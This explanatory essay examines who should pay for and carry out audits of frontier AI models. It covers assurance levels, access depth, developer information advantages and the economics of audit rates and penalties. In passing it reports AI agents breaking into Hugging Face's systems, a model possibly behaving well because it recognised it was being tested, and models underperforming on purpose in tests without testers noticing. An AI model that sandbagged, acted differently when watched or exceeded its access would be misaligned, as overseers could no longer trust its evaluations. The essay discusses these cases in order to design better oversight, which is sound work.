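# Who should pay for and carry out audits of frontier AI models when the developer knows more than the auditor

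## What an audit of a frontier model is, and the choices behind "who audits"

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that developers have reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In an audit of a frontier model, someone other than the developer uses non-public information to examine what the model can do or whether the developer's claims about it are true. Outside audits have long been routine in finance and aviation, but they are new in AI, and in 2026 it was still unsettled who should carry them out and who should pay.

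On 29 September that year, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is one page long and has no rules for how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In October, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. In November, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, named four outside evaluators, on terms that many safety researchers found much narrower than its chief executive had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety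 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Funding, like access, was unsettled. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed the funding of evaluators among the questions the pledges left unanswered, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions.

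### Evaluation, verification and audit

The most detailed attempt to define the terms is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from evaluation organisations, universities and policy institutes. It uses "evaluation" to mean measuring something, such as how many of several hundred questions on laboratory biology a model answers correctly. "Verification" means checking a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that it used a certain amount of computing power for training, or that its safety filters were running during a test.

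An audit may contain both, but it differs from them because it is done by an outsider with access to inside information. An academic who tests the public version of ChatGPT is doing an evaluation rather than an audit, because she sees only what any customer sees. Work by a developer's own safety team isn't an audit either, even though the team sees nearly everything, because it is employed by the company whose claims are in question.

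Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not just one model, because a developer runs many models at once, including internal research versions, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and miss something riskier running elsewhere in the company. An unchanged model can also behave differently when the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues call mistakes of this sort abstraction errors, in which the auditor treats a part as if it stood for the whole.

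In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in that conclusion, since it was preparing to offer the kind of embedded work the paper calls necessary. The point about timing still holds, because auditors who start looking after development has ended cannot catch events as they happen during development.

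### What the auditor gets to see

How much an auditor can find depends heavily on their access to the model, which the field sorts into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions or tasks and reads its responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and perhaps its documentation. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the internals in full, change parts of them and run the model again.

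In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define a grey-box auditor as one who sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or some of its activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs). A white-box auditor has full access to the internals and can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what it becomes capable of. "Black-box" can mean somewhat different things in published reports. Charnock and colleagues allow a black-box auditor to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues counts this as grey-box access.

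An auditor also needs more than access to the model. Charnock and colleagues count information (about training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results) and time as separate needs, and time is often scarce. They note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

More of each should reduce both false negatives, where a dangerous capability goes unnoticed, and false positives, where the evaluator overestimates a capability. Deeper access also has drawbacks. Outsiders could leak trade secrets or details of how to get around the safeguards, and the developer's staff must spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal protections can probably contain these problems, and they point to other industries where auditors routinely handle secrets.

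### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same model can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels are best understood by what the auditor still has to accept without checking.

An AAL-1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of the system and a limited set of internal documents, and accepts the developer's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can reveal dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss anything the developer deliberately conceals, and capabilities that appear only with skilled elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing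 found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. For that review, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. With grey-box access, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model being audited is the one customers get. These checks are enough to catch sloppiness or selective reporting of favourable test results. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

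AAL-3 drops most of that second assumption. The lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access and may examine any part of the company. It also tracks the company's use of computing power, so a large training run is hard to hide. These conditions should expose most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious outsider would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are extreme, because a determined company might tamper with the monitoring.

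AAL-4 is for that outsider. Several independently selected teams would verify the hardware and software, with unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Their conclusions should hold even if the developer takes every chance to cheat. AAL-4 is modeled on arms control, and one use Brundage and colleagues have in mind is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

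They advise every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the companies with the most advanced models to aim for AAL-2 in the near term. As of January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with early investment the two might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost \$300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit about \$1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these figures as very uncertain.

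The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because an auditor below AAL-3 can find a developer's mistakes but will probably not find fraud. Both the floor and the near-term goal are below AAL-3. The levels also come with conditions on the auditor. At AAL-2, an audit firm should draw its revenue from several clients; at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay; at AAL-4, government involvement is likely necessary. These conditions are the judgment of the people proposing the scheme, some of whom work for organisations that would carry out the audits, and nobody has yet tested them on frontier developers.

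### Six choices inside one question

Asking who should audit a frontier model means asking who should set the standard, select the auditor, pay, do the testing, judge the result and decide what the public gets to read. These need not be the same people.

The standard for an audit can be the law, industry practice or the developer's own policy. If the standard is weak, the audit will be weak even when the auditor is independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a company claims only to have "thought about safety", confirming the claim is worth little.

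In ordinary business, whoever chooses an auditor usually also pays it, but the two roles can be separated. An auditor can still depend on a developer that doesn't pay it. NPR reports that METR takes no ordinary payment from AI companies, but METR has disclosed that it works with non-public models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

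Testing and judging are also easy to confuse. A tester may find that a model completes most steps of a simulated cyberattack, but under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides whether that makes the model too dangerous to release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions. Control over publication can also be divided. In its pilot with OpenAI, the nonprofit Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

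Three broad arrangements fill the six places differently. In a government-run audit, public employees do the work, funded by the public budget or a compulsory fee. In a developer-hired audit, the developer chooses and contracts with a private body, with or without a fee. In a mixed arrangement, private bodies carry out the audit, but the law requires it or a public body licenses, assigns, pays or inspects them.

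| Choice | Government-run | Developer-hired | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Legislature or agency | Developer, perhaps with the auditor | Usually a public body |
| Selects the auditor | Agency, from its own staff | Developer | Public body, or developer from a licensed list |
| Pays | Public budget or compulsory fee | Developer, donors or the auditor itself | Developer, a levy or the public budget |
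| Does the testing | Public employees | Private body | Private body |
| Judges the result | Agency | Auditor reports, developer decides | Auditor, with a public body able to review |
| Decides what is published | Agency, within secrecy law | The contract between the two | Public rules |

The columns are pure types, and real cases often share features with neighbouring columns. The UK institute's testers are public employees paid with public money, but they had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not extend it themselves. Mixed arrangements vary most. In American financial auditing, for example, private firms audit listed companies, the companies pay them, and a non-profit oversight board created by federal law sets auditing standards and inspects and disciplines the firms.

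That example also shows that who pays for an audit and who carries it out are separate choices. Government can charge developers a compulsory fee and test models with its own staff, or it can pool the fees and use them to hire private auditors. Brundage and colleagues add insurers, business customers and industry-wide levies as possible sources of funding. They recommend none of these, saying there is still little evidence about how they perform.

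### What would make one arrangement better than another

The better auditing arrangement is the one with the smaller sum of expected harm, which is the probability of a harmful outcome multiplied by its size, and everything society gives up to reduce that harm. Audits use skilled people, computing power and the time of the developer's staff. Safeguards cost money and can make a model less useful, even when they are fully warranted. An auditor who wrongly flags a harmless model also delays whatever good it would have done.

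The strictest audit regime is not necessarily the best. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper about audits in general, calculates the value of auditing if checks were free and never wrong, and treats that as an upper limit. When checks cost something and sometimes accuse the innocent, welfare in the model rises with the amount of auditing up to a single peak and then falls. The model is not about frontier AI and does not show where the peak would be in that case. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar practical concern that a small company unable to manage even a light audit might never launch its product.

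In this accounting, the fee a developer pays an auditor is a transfer between them, and the cost to society is the work that the fee buys. Leaving aside the cost of raising taxes, the same audit has the same social cost whether the developer, a donor or the public pays for it. Who pays affects the total by changing what the auditor looks for and reports.

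## What the developer knows, and why it may not say

By the time an outside auditor starts work, the developer has usually spent months testing the model and using it in-house, so it knows things the auditor doesn't. Economists call this private information. Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, says that regulators often can't observe an AI developer's true costs, motives or day-to-day behaviour, and that developers who know this act strategically. How much an auditor can do about it depends on what is hidden.

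### Hidden type, hidden action and shared ignorance

Economists speak of a hidden type when one side knows a fact about itself or its product that the other side can't see, in this case that the model is dangerous. For example, a developer might find that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon when the safety filters are off, but publish only the results with the filters on. Charnock and colleagues note that developers do sometimes report only results with safeguards applied, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them.

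A hidden action is something the developer did or failed to do. A low score on a test of hacking skill may mean that the model is bad at hacking, or that the developer barely tried to get it to succeed. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could learn a lot from full test reports and transcripts, though evaluators often get much less. For one evaluation in 2025, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but such a statement reveals little about how hard OpenAI had looked.

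Sometimes the developer doesn't know either, because nobody has brought out everything the model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by the evaluator Apollo Research, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic could have been completely honest without settling whether that was the reason. A model's capabilities can also be unclear to both developer and auditor, since it can do much better once someone connects it to the right tools.

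Auditors can fix these problems to different degrees. They can uncover a hidden type by reading the developer's internal results or by repeating the tests with the filters off. To uncover hidden actions, they need records and interviews, because tests of the finished model show little about how carefully the developer tested it. The auditor's independence matters most when the developer already knows about a problem. Checking the developer's honesty does nothing about shared ignorance, where the auditor has to find something the developer missed. Competence matters most in that case, because the search takes skill as well as time and computing power.

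A developer may also have no proof that a system is dangerous, but a private opinion about how likely that is. In the model that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) present in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a tax on the harm that AI causes fails to produce the best outcome, partly because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or needs a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide between release and withdrawal. The trial replaces the developer's private opinion with evidence that both sides can see, but any danger it doesn't reveal stays unknown to both.

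### Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

A developer has reason to understate a model's capabilities if a finding of dangerous capability would mean expensive safeguards or a late release. It also has reason to overstate them, because investors and customers pay for capable models.

Developers often have reason to overstate a capability to customers and understate the same one to regulators. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, is valuable to a security firm and worrying to a regulator. Without lying to either, the developer can show customers the best of many runs, with every helpful tool attached, and show the regulator an ordinary run with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues warn about both practices. They think developers would find it harder to cherry-pick the best runs if outsiders had stable access to one version of the model and could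 repeat the tests. Apart from this warning, the main reason to suspect developers of overstatement is their obvious commercial motive.

An auditor can't assume that the true figure is higher than the reported one. It has to ask who the figure was meant for and under what conditions the developer produced it.

The incentive to understate also affects which tests a developer runs. A company that never tests for a dangerous capability can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Not testing is a hidden action that leaves both the developer and the auditor ignorant, and an auditor who reads only the existing results will find nothing wrong.

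### Models used only inside the company

Some of the most capable models have no customers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. Developers normally test and refine models internally for months before release, and much of this is good for safety.

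Developers have a commercial reason to keep a model in-house if it speeds up research, because it is worth more to them when competitors can't buy it. AI Frontiers predicts that this incentive will grow as models get better at technical work. Models can do harm without being released, because they may have access to the company's code and the systems that train later models.

Outsiders at least knew about the mathematics model. An auditor with access only to the public product can't learn that an internal model exists unless the developer mentions it. Even an auditor who does know may not be free to say so, as in Transluce's pilot with OpenAI.

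### Why silence might be enough to expose a bad product

A classic argument in economics predicts that most developers will disclose what they know, even when they would gain from hiding bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later.

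Suppose the label on a box of apples reads "at least six apples". A sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller can predict this, so he prints the true number. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly finds that buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

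The argument may be easier to see with several sellers, such as five developers whose models have safety grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and whose customers pay \$1 million per grade.

1. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average grade of 3 and pay \$3 million for any model.
2. The developers with grades 4 and 5 can earn more by proving their grades, so they do.
3. Customers now know that a silent developer has a grade of 1, 2 or 3, so they pay only \$2 million. The developer with grade 3 then proves its grade.
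4. The price for a silent developer falls to \$1.5 million, and the developer with grade 2 proves its grade too.

Only the worst developer stays silent, so others can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Grossman shows that this result holds even for a monopolist with a new product, which fairly describes a developer briefly ahead of everyone else.

If this worked for frontier AI, a law against lying might be nearly all the regulation needed to get developers to disclose the facts. But *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the argument needs antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. The argument's other conditions seem even less likely to hold for frontier AI.

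**Verifiable evidence.** Grossman contrasts a count of apples, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check because it isn't clear what "best" means. The claim that a model can't help a terrorist is closer to the doctor's. Grossman shows that when a product's quality is hard to verify, a warranty against some visible failure, such as a car breaking down, can substitute for verifiable evidence. The equivalent for a frontier model would be a promise to pay for any harm it causes. That promise isn't worth much if the harm is hard to trace to the model or exceeds everything the company owns.

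**Costless disclosure.** Publishing detailed test results can reveal information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in the safeguards, or trade secrets. A developer with a safe model therefore has legitimate reasons to withhold them, and developers with worse reasons can cite the same ones. In the example with five developers, suppose proving a grade costs \$1.2 million. The grade 5 developer still gains by paying for proof, and once it does, so does the grade 4 developer. But the grade 3 developer would gain only \$1 million by proving its grade, so it stays silent, and customers can't distinguish it from the developers with grades 1 and 2.

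Grossman's theory requires an audience that knows what is missing. His buyers know that there is a box and that the seller knows what's in it. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, or whether the developer ever tested it for a particular danger, so they can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or has none to report. Real audiences can also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers of information. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reproduces their summary, which reports that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they believed about the receivers.

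Grossman's argument also depends on the buyer bearing the loss from whatever the seller hides, as the buyer of apples does. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger build a weapon, so she has little reason to pay less when the developer is silent about that risk. Most of the people at risk are not customers, so they cannot respond by paying less.

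So a frontier developer's silence is only weak evidence that it is hiding something. Auditors could restore some of the conditions that would make silence stronger evidence. They can check claims that the public can't, look at sensitive results without publishing them, and find out which models and tests exist. How much of this they can do depends on what they are allowed to do, and most have had to rely on black-box tests.

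### Why black-box tests show only a minimum

If a model in a black-box test breaks into a network without help, it can break into networks like that one. A failed test could mean that the model lacks the skill, but it could also mean that the tester asked in the wrong way, a filter blocked the answer, the model refused, or it needed better tools. A model's capability is the most it can do under any method of asking, but the tester sees only the most it did under the methods tried. The test result is therefore a lower bound on capability, assuming the successes are real and the model didn't, say, memorise the answers during training.

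A test can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average, the probability that it fails every time in a test of 100 attempts is about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. More attempts would fix this problem, but they wouldn't help with a method the tester never thought of.

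*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why testers are likely to miss such methods. Testers can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). A developer that knows the tests in advance can also train the model to behave well on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

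Deeper access gives an auditor a better idea of the most a model can do. Fine-tuning the model may bring out dormant abilities, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training. Charnock and colleagues add less drastic options, such as testing a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or reading its chain of thought to see whether a wrong answer reflects inability or something else. Inside information, such as which dual-use subjects were in the training data, helps the auditor decide where to look. None of these methods proves that a capability is absent, but each rules out some of the other explanations for a failed test.

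External evaluators often lack most of this. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators often can't verify the information they do get, and that with three weeks or less they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The model may also deliberately underperform in tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably tell models that did this from harmless ones.

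### Setting the stakes so that bad developers stay out

Perhaps a regulator that can't see inside the model can still get the developer to act on what it knows. A developer that believes its model will fail has a reason not to apply for a licence if applying is expensive and passing by luck wouldn't be too profitable.

Say a licence application costs \$10 million and passing the test is worth \$100 million. A developer with a bad model that has an 8% chance of passing can expect to earn \$8 million, less than the fee, so it doesn't apply. A developer with a good model that has a 60% chance can expect \$60 million, so it applies. The regulator hasn't learned anything about either model before the developers decide. It only needs to make sure that every bad model has no more than a 10% chance of passing, which is the fee divided by the value of passing.

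*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a scheme of this type can be perfect, meaning that every non-compliant provider stays out and every compliant one comes in. In its model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses from a menu of licences, each of which caps the price the provider may charge, based on the test evidence. The main theorem is that a perfect scheme exists if and only if the set of banned patterns of evidence is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of banned patterns is also banned.

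A provider can get around a ban on specific patterns of test results by mixing models. Suppose a test sorts results into three classes, and the regulator bans three patterns: 35%, 35% and 30%; 35%, 30% and 35%; and 30%, 35% and 35%. A provider with three bad models, one for each pattern, can send each customer's request to one of them at random. The combined results are one third in each class, which the regulator hasn't banned. In a simulation of this case by Singh and colleagues, a regulator that checked the three patterns separately gave the provider a licence. When the regulator also banned every mixture of the three, the provider had no reason to enter.

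They also tried the approach on real image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. In the training data, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could rely on the background instead of the bird. The entry fee was 15 and the maximum licence payout was 250. A model trained to rely less on the background eventually earned the maximum, while the one that relied on it never earned back the fee.

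The theorem poses a problem for checklists, which regulators often use as rules. Suppose a model must score at least 80% on each of two safety tests. Model A scores 70% and 100%, and model B scores 100% and 70%, so both fail. A provider that randomly sends half of its requests to each would score 85% on both tests and pass. If the regulator rejects every pair of scores that a mixture could produce, it also shuts out an honest provider whose single model scores 85% on both. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a measure that avoids this problem, such as a weighted average, but a good result on one danger could then make up for a bad result on another.

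The scheme also assumes that providers are rational and know how their models will perform. It therefore addresses hidden types but not shared ignorance, where a developer enters in good faith with a model that is worse than it thinks. It also doesn't overcome the limits of black-box tests. If a dangerous capability never shows up in the test, the developer knows the model will pass and is willing to pay the fee. Finally, a licence to sell doesn't restrict a model that the developer only uses itself.

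### Developers that know where the auditor will look

Even a developer that wants to make its model safer may focus on the wrong harms if it knows what the auditor can see. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who monitors several kinds of harm through statistics with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor has limited capacity to follow up on suspicious results, and can reduce the noise in one statistic only by accepting more in another. It decides how much follow-up and how much noise to assign to each harm, then announces the plan. The developer then chooses how much effort to spend on reducing each harm. It wants to minimise the harm that the audit detects plus the cost of its own effort, so it works hardest on the harms the auditor is best able to detect.

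Burnat and Davidson measure how badly this turns out with what they call the welfare-weighted observability gap:

$$B_w = \sum_j w_j\,(1-\eta_j)\,g_j$$

For each harm j, g is how much of it remains after the developer's efforts, w is how much society cares about it, and η is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the auditor can see it. The gap is large when serious harm remains and the auditor can't see it well.

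The worked example has three harms of equal size, and society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer makes the same small effort on all three, each harm falls by about 16%, and the gap is 3.31. If the auditor puts 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of its accuracy budget into the most important harm, the developer shifts its effort toward that harm too. That harm then falls by about 31%, the other two fall by about 5% each, and the gap shrinks by 17% to 2.74.

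The drop in the gap overstates the improvement, because most of it comes from the auditor seeing the important harm better and only a little from the developer doing less harm. The total remaining harm, weighted by how much society cares, falls only from 4.19 to 3.97, or about 5%.

In simulations, Burnat and Davidson compared an auditor who anticipates the developer's reaction with one who spreads attention evenly. Anticipating the reaction reduced the gap by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more. It also did 13–20% better than dividing attention according to how much each harm matters. Auditing hardest where the initial harm is largest isn't always best either, because it ignores how the developer will respond.

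All of these numbers come from synthetic data, and nobody has shown that real developers react this precisely. The developer in the model also can't conceal anything or interfere with the statistics, which probably makes the auditor's job easier than it would be in reality. But the developer does know the auditor's whole plan before it starts, and an auditor who kept some of the tests secret would be harder to plan around.

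## How often and how deeply to audit

Checking every claim a developer makes about every model would be expensive and would mostly confirm true claims. Tax authorities have the same problem, so they accept most returns as filed, check some of them, and punish the people they catch lying.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, developed a theory of this practice, which economists now call costly state verification. In one version, a firm has raised money from an investor, and only the firm knows how much it earned. The investor can find out only through an audit, which costs money but is never wrong. If audits can't be random, the best contract resembles an ordinary bond. The firm pays a fixed sum without being audited, but if it says it can't pay, the investor audits it and accepts less. Only reports of low earnings need checking,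 because the firm can gain only by understating its earnings.

Townsend then shows that random audits can be better still. Suppose an auditor checks every firm that reports a bad year and takes everything from any firm caught lying. A firm with a good year would lose so much if caught that it would tell the truth even if the auditor skipped some checks, so the auditor can save money by skipping them. If punishments were unlimited, the auditor could skip almost every check. But a firm can't lose more than it has, so the auditor has to keep checking at some minimum rate.

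A frontier AI developer gains by telling a regulator that a dangerous model is safe, but rarely by saying that a safe model is dangerous. The auditor can therefore believe any developer that reports its model is dangerous, and check some of those that report theirs is safe. The audit model below drops the assumption that audits are never wrong, because that assumption fits frontier AI worst.

### The lowest audit rate that deters a false report

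Suppose a developer discovers that its model is dangerous. It can say so and pay s for safeguards, or it can call the model safe. If it calls the model safe, an auditor examines the model with probability a, and an audit detects the danger with probability d. If the audit detects the danger, the developer pays a penalty F as well as s.

An honest report costs s for certain. A false one costs F + s with probability a × d, and otherwise nothing. A developer that cares only about the money reports truthfully when

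$$a\,d\,(F+s) \ge s$$

The lowest audit probability that achieves this is

$$a^* = \frac{s}{d\,(F+s)}$$

Suppose the safeguards cost \$200 million, the penalty is \$800 million, and an audit detects half of all dangerous models. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this example unless a source is named.) A developer caught making a false report pays \$1 billion for the penalty and the safeguards, so a 20% chance of being caught is enough to make lying unprofitable. Because an audit detects only half of dangerous models, the auditor has to examine 40% of the models that developers call safe. If audits detected 85% of dangerous models, examining about 24% would be enough.

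Audits below the required rate accomplish little. If the auditor examines 20% of models and detects half of the dangerous ones it examines, lying is worth the risk, so every developer with a dangerous model lies and nine in ten get away with it. At a rate of 40%, none of them lies. In practice, lying would decline more gradually as the audit rate rose, because developers differ in what safeguards would cost them and what they would lose if caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that with a mixed population like this, the best single audit rate can be one that deters only some would-be cheats. Some remaining dishonesty therefore doesn't prove that there is too little auditing.

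The formula covers only developers that know their model is dangerous, because a penalty for lying doesn't affect a developer that has never checked. It also assumes that the auditor will keep auditing at the announced rate even when it expects to find nothing.

### Penalties too small to deter anyone

If the penalty is \$50 million instead of \$800 million, the required audit rate rises to 94% when audits detect 85% of dangerous models. When they detect only half, the required rate is 160%, so developers would still profit from lying even if the auditor examined every model.

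For a given quality of audit, the smallest penalty that can work is s(1 − d)/d. In the example, this is \$200 million when audits detect half of dangerous models and about \$35 million when they detect 85%. If the penalty is below this minimum, more frequent audits won't help, and the regulator needs better audits or a larger penalty.

Auditing the same model several times could help, but only if each audit can catch problems the others miss. Three independent audits that each detect half of dangerous models would together detect 87.5%, enough to make the \$50 million penalty work. If the three audits use the same standard tests, they will tend to miss the same problems and may detect little more than a single audit would.

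Maximum fines under current law vary widely. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of \$20 billion, the maximum would be \$600 million. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, caps fines at \$1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps them at \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones.

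| Penalty, with safeguards costing \$200 million | Audit rate needed if audits detect 50% | Audit rate needed if audits detect 85% |
|---|---|---|
| \$800 million (invented) | 40% | 24% |
| \$600 million (EU ceiling, \$20 billion turnover) | 50% | 29% |
| \$50 million (invented) | Impossible (160%) | 94% |
| \$1 million (California, one violation) | Impossible (199%) | Impossible (117%) |

With a \$1 million fine, a developer that lies pays \$201 million if caught, while an honest one pays \$200 million, so an audit would need a more than 99% chance of exposing the lie to deter it. The same fine could deter a developer from lying to avoid safeguards that cost \$1 million, and the required audit rate would then be 59% if audits detect 85% of lies. But it would do little to stop developers from avoiding expensive safeguards, which they have the most reason to avoid.

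The legal maximum fine is a poor guide to F, which could be lower or higher. Regulators often fine companies less than the maximum, but one false report might count as several violations. F also includes the developer's other losses from being caught, such as lost customers, lawsuits and months without sales while the model is off the market. For a company whose customers are banks and governments, these other losses could easily be larger than a state fine, though they depend on the public or the customers finding out.

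### What false alarms cost

Audits cost money, and auditors sometimes judge safe models to be unsafe. Both are reasons to stop at the lowest sufficient audit rate, though the formula so far accounts for neither. The second matters more, at least in this example.

Suppose 80% of models are safe, and the auditor wrongly holds back 5% of the safe models it examines, at a cost of \$200 million each. At an audit rate of 94%, the expected loss per model, audited or not, is 0.8 × 0.94 × 0.05 × \$200 million, or about \$7.5 million. At a rate of 24%, it is about \$1.9 million. Each audit of a safe model has an expected false-alarm loss of \$10 million, about ten times what Brundage and colleagues estimate a several-month AAL-2 audit costs. The auditor's fee may therefore be a small part of what audits cost society.

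False alarms also explain why welfare in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* peaks at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating. Auditing less than this lets cheats through. Once cheating is deterred, more audits only add wrongful accusations, and if audits become frequent enough, honest applicants stop applying.

Raising the penalty and auditing less reduces honest developers' losses from false alarms if a wrongly accused developer loses only the \$200 million from the delay. If it must also pay the penalty, the saving disappears. In the example, honest developers lose an average of \$9.4 million per model that comes up whether the penalty is \$50 million or \$800 million, because the required audit rate falls exactly as fast as the cost of an accusation rises. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* assumes that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty.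 A planner who cares about that harm then prefers moderate penalties and more checks, while a private firm that doesn't bear it prefers the harshest penalty it can impose and few checks.

The paper models people such as loan applicants rather than frontier developers. Nobody could calculate the peak for frontier developers, because s, d and F are all uncertain. Setting the rate ten percentage points too high would cost \$0.8 million per model in false alarms in the example above, but setting it slightly too low would let through most of the dangerous models. If those models could do serious harm, a regulator unsure of the figures should probably err on the high side.

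### A fixed budget against a price per audit

When an auditor has a fixed budget, each extra false report makes the others harder to catch, which the formula doesn't show. Suppose 25 models come up in a year, 20 safe and five dangerous. The required audit rate is 40%, and the auditor can afford nine audits.

If all five developers with dangerous models admit it, the auditor's nine audits cover 45% of the 20 reports that claim a model is safe, and none of the five would gain by lying. If all five lie, there are 25 such reports, so the audit rate falls to 36% and they gain by lying. Either situation can persist once developers expect it. A tenth audit would rule out the situation in which all five lie, because the auditor could then check 40% of the 25 reports, which is enough to deter lying.

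Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general result of this kind for claims such as applications for welfare benefits. They assume that when there are several equilibria, claimants settle on the one worst for the auditor. If the audit budget is at or below a certain threshold, everyone claiming the highest benefit is an equilibrium however the auditor spends the money. The threshold is the number of claimants multiplied by the extra gain from claiming the highest benefit rather than the next highest, divided by the penalty for a false claim.

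In the alternative version of their model, the auditor pays for each audit and can do as many as it wants. It can then promise to check 40% of reports, however many arrive. This suggests that funding for frontier AI audits should grow automatically with the number of models, whoever provides the money.

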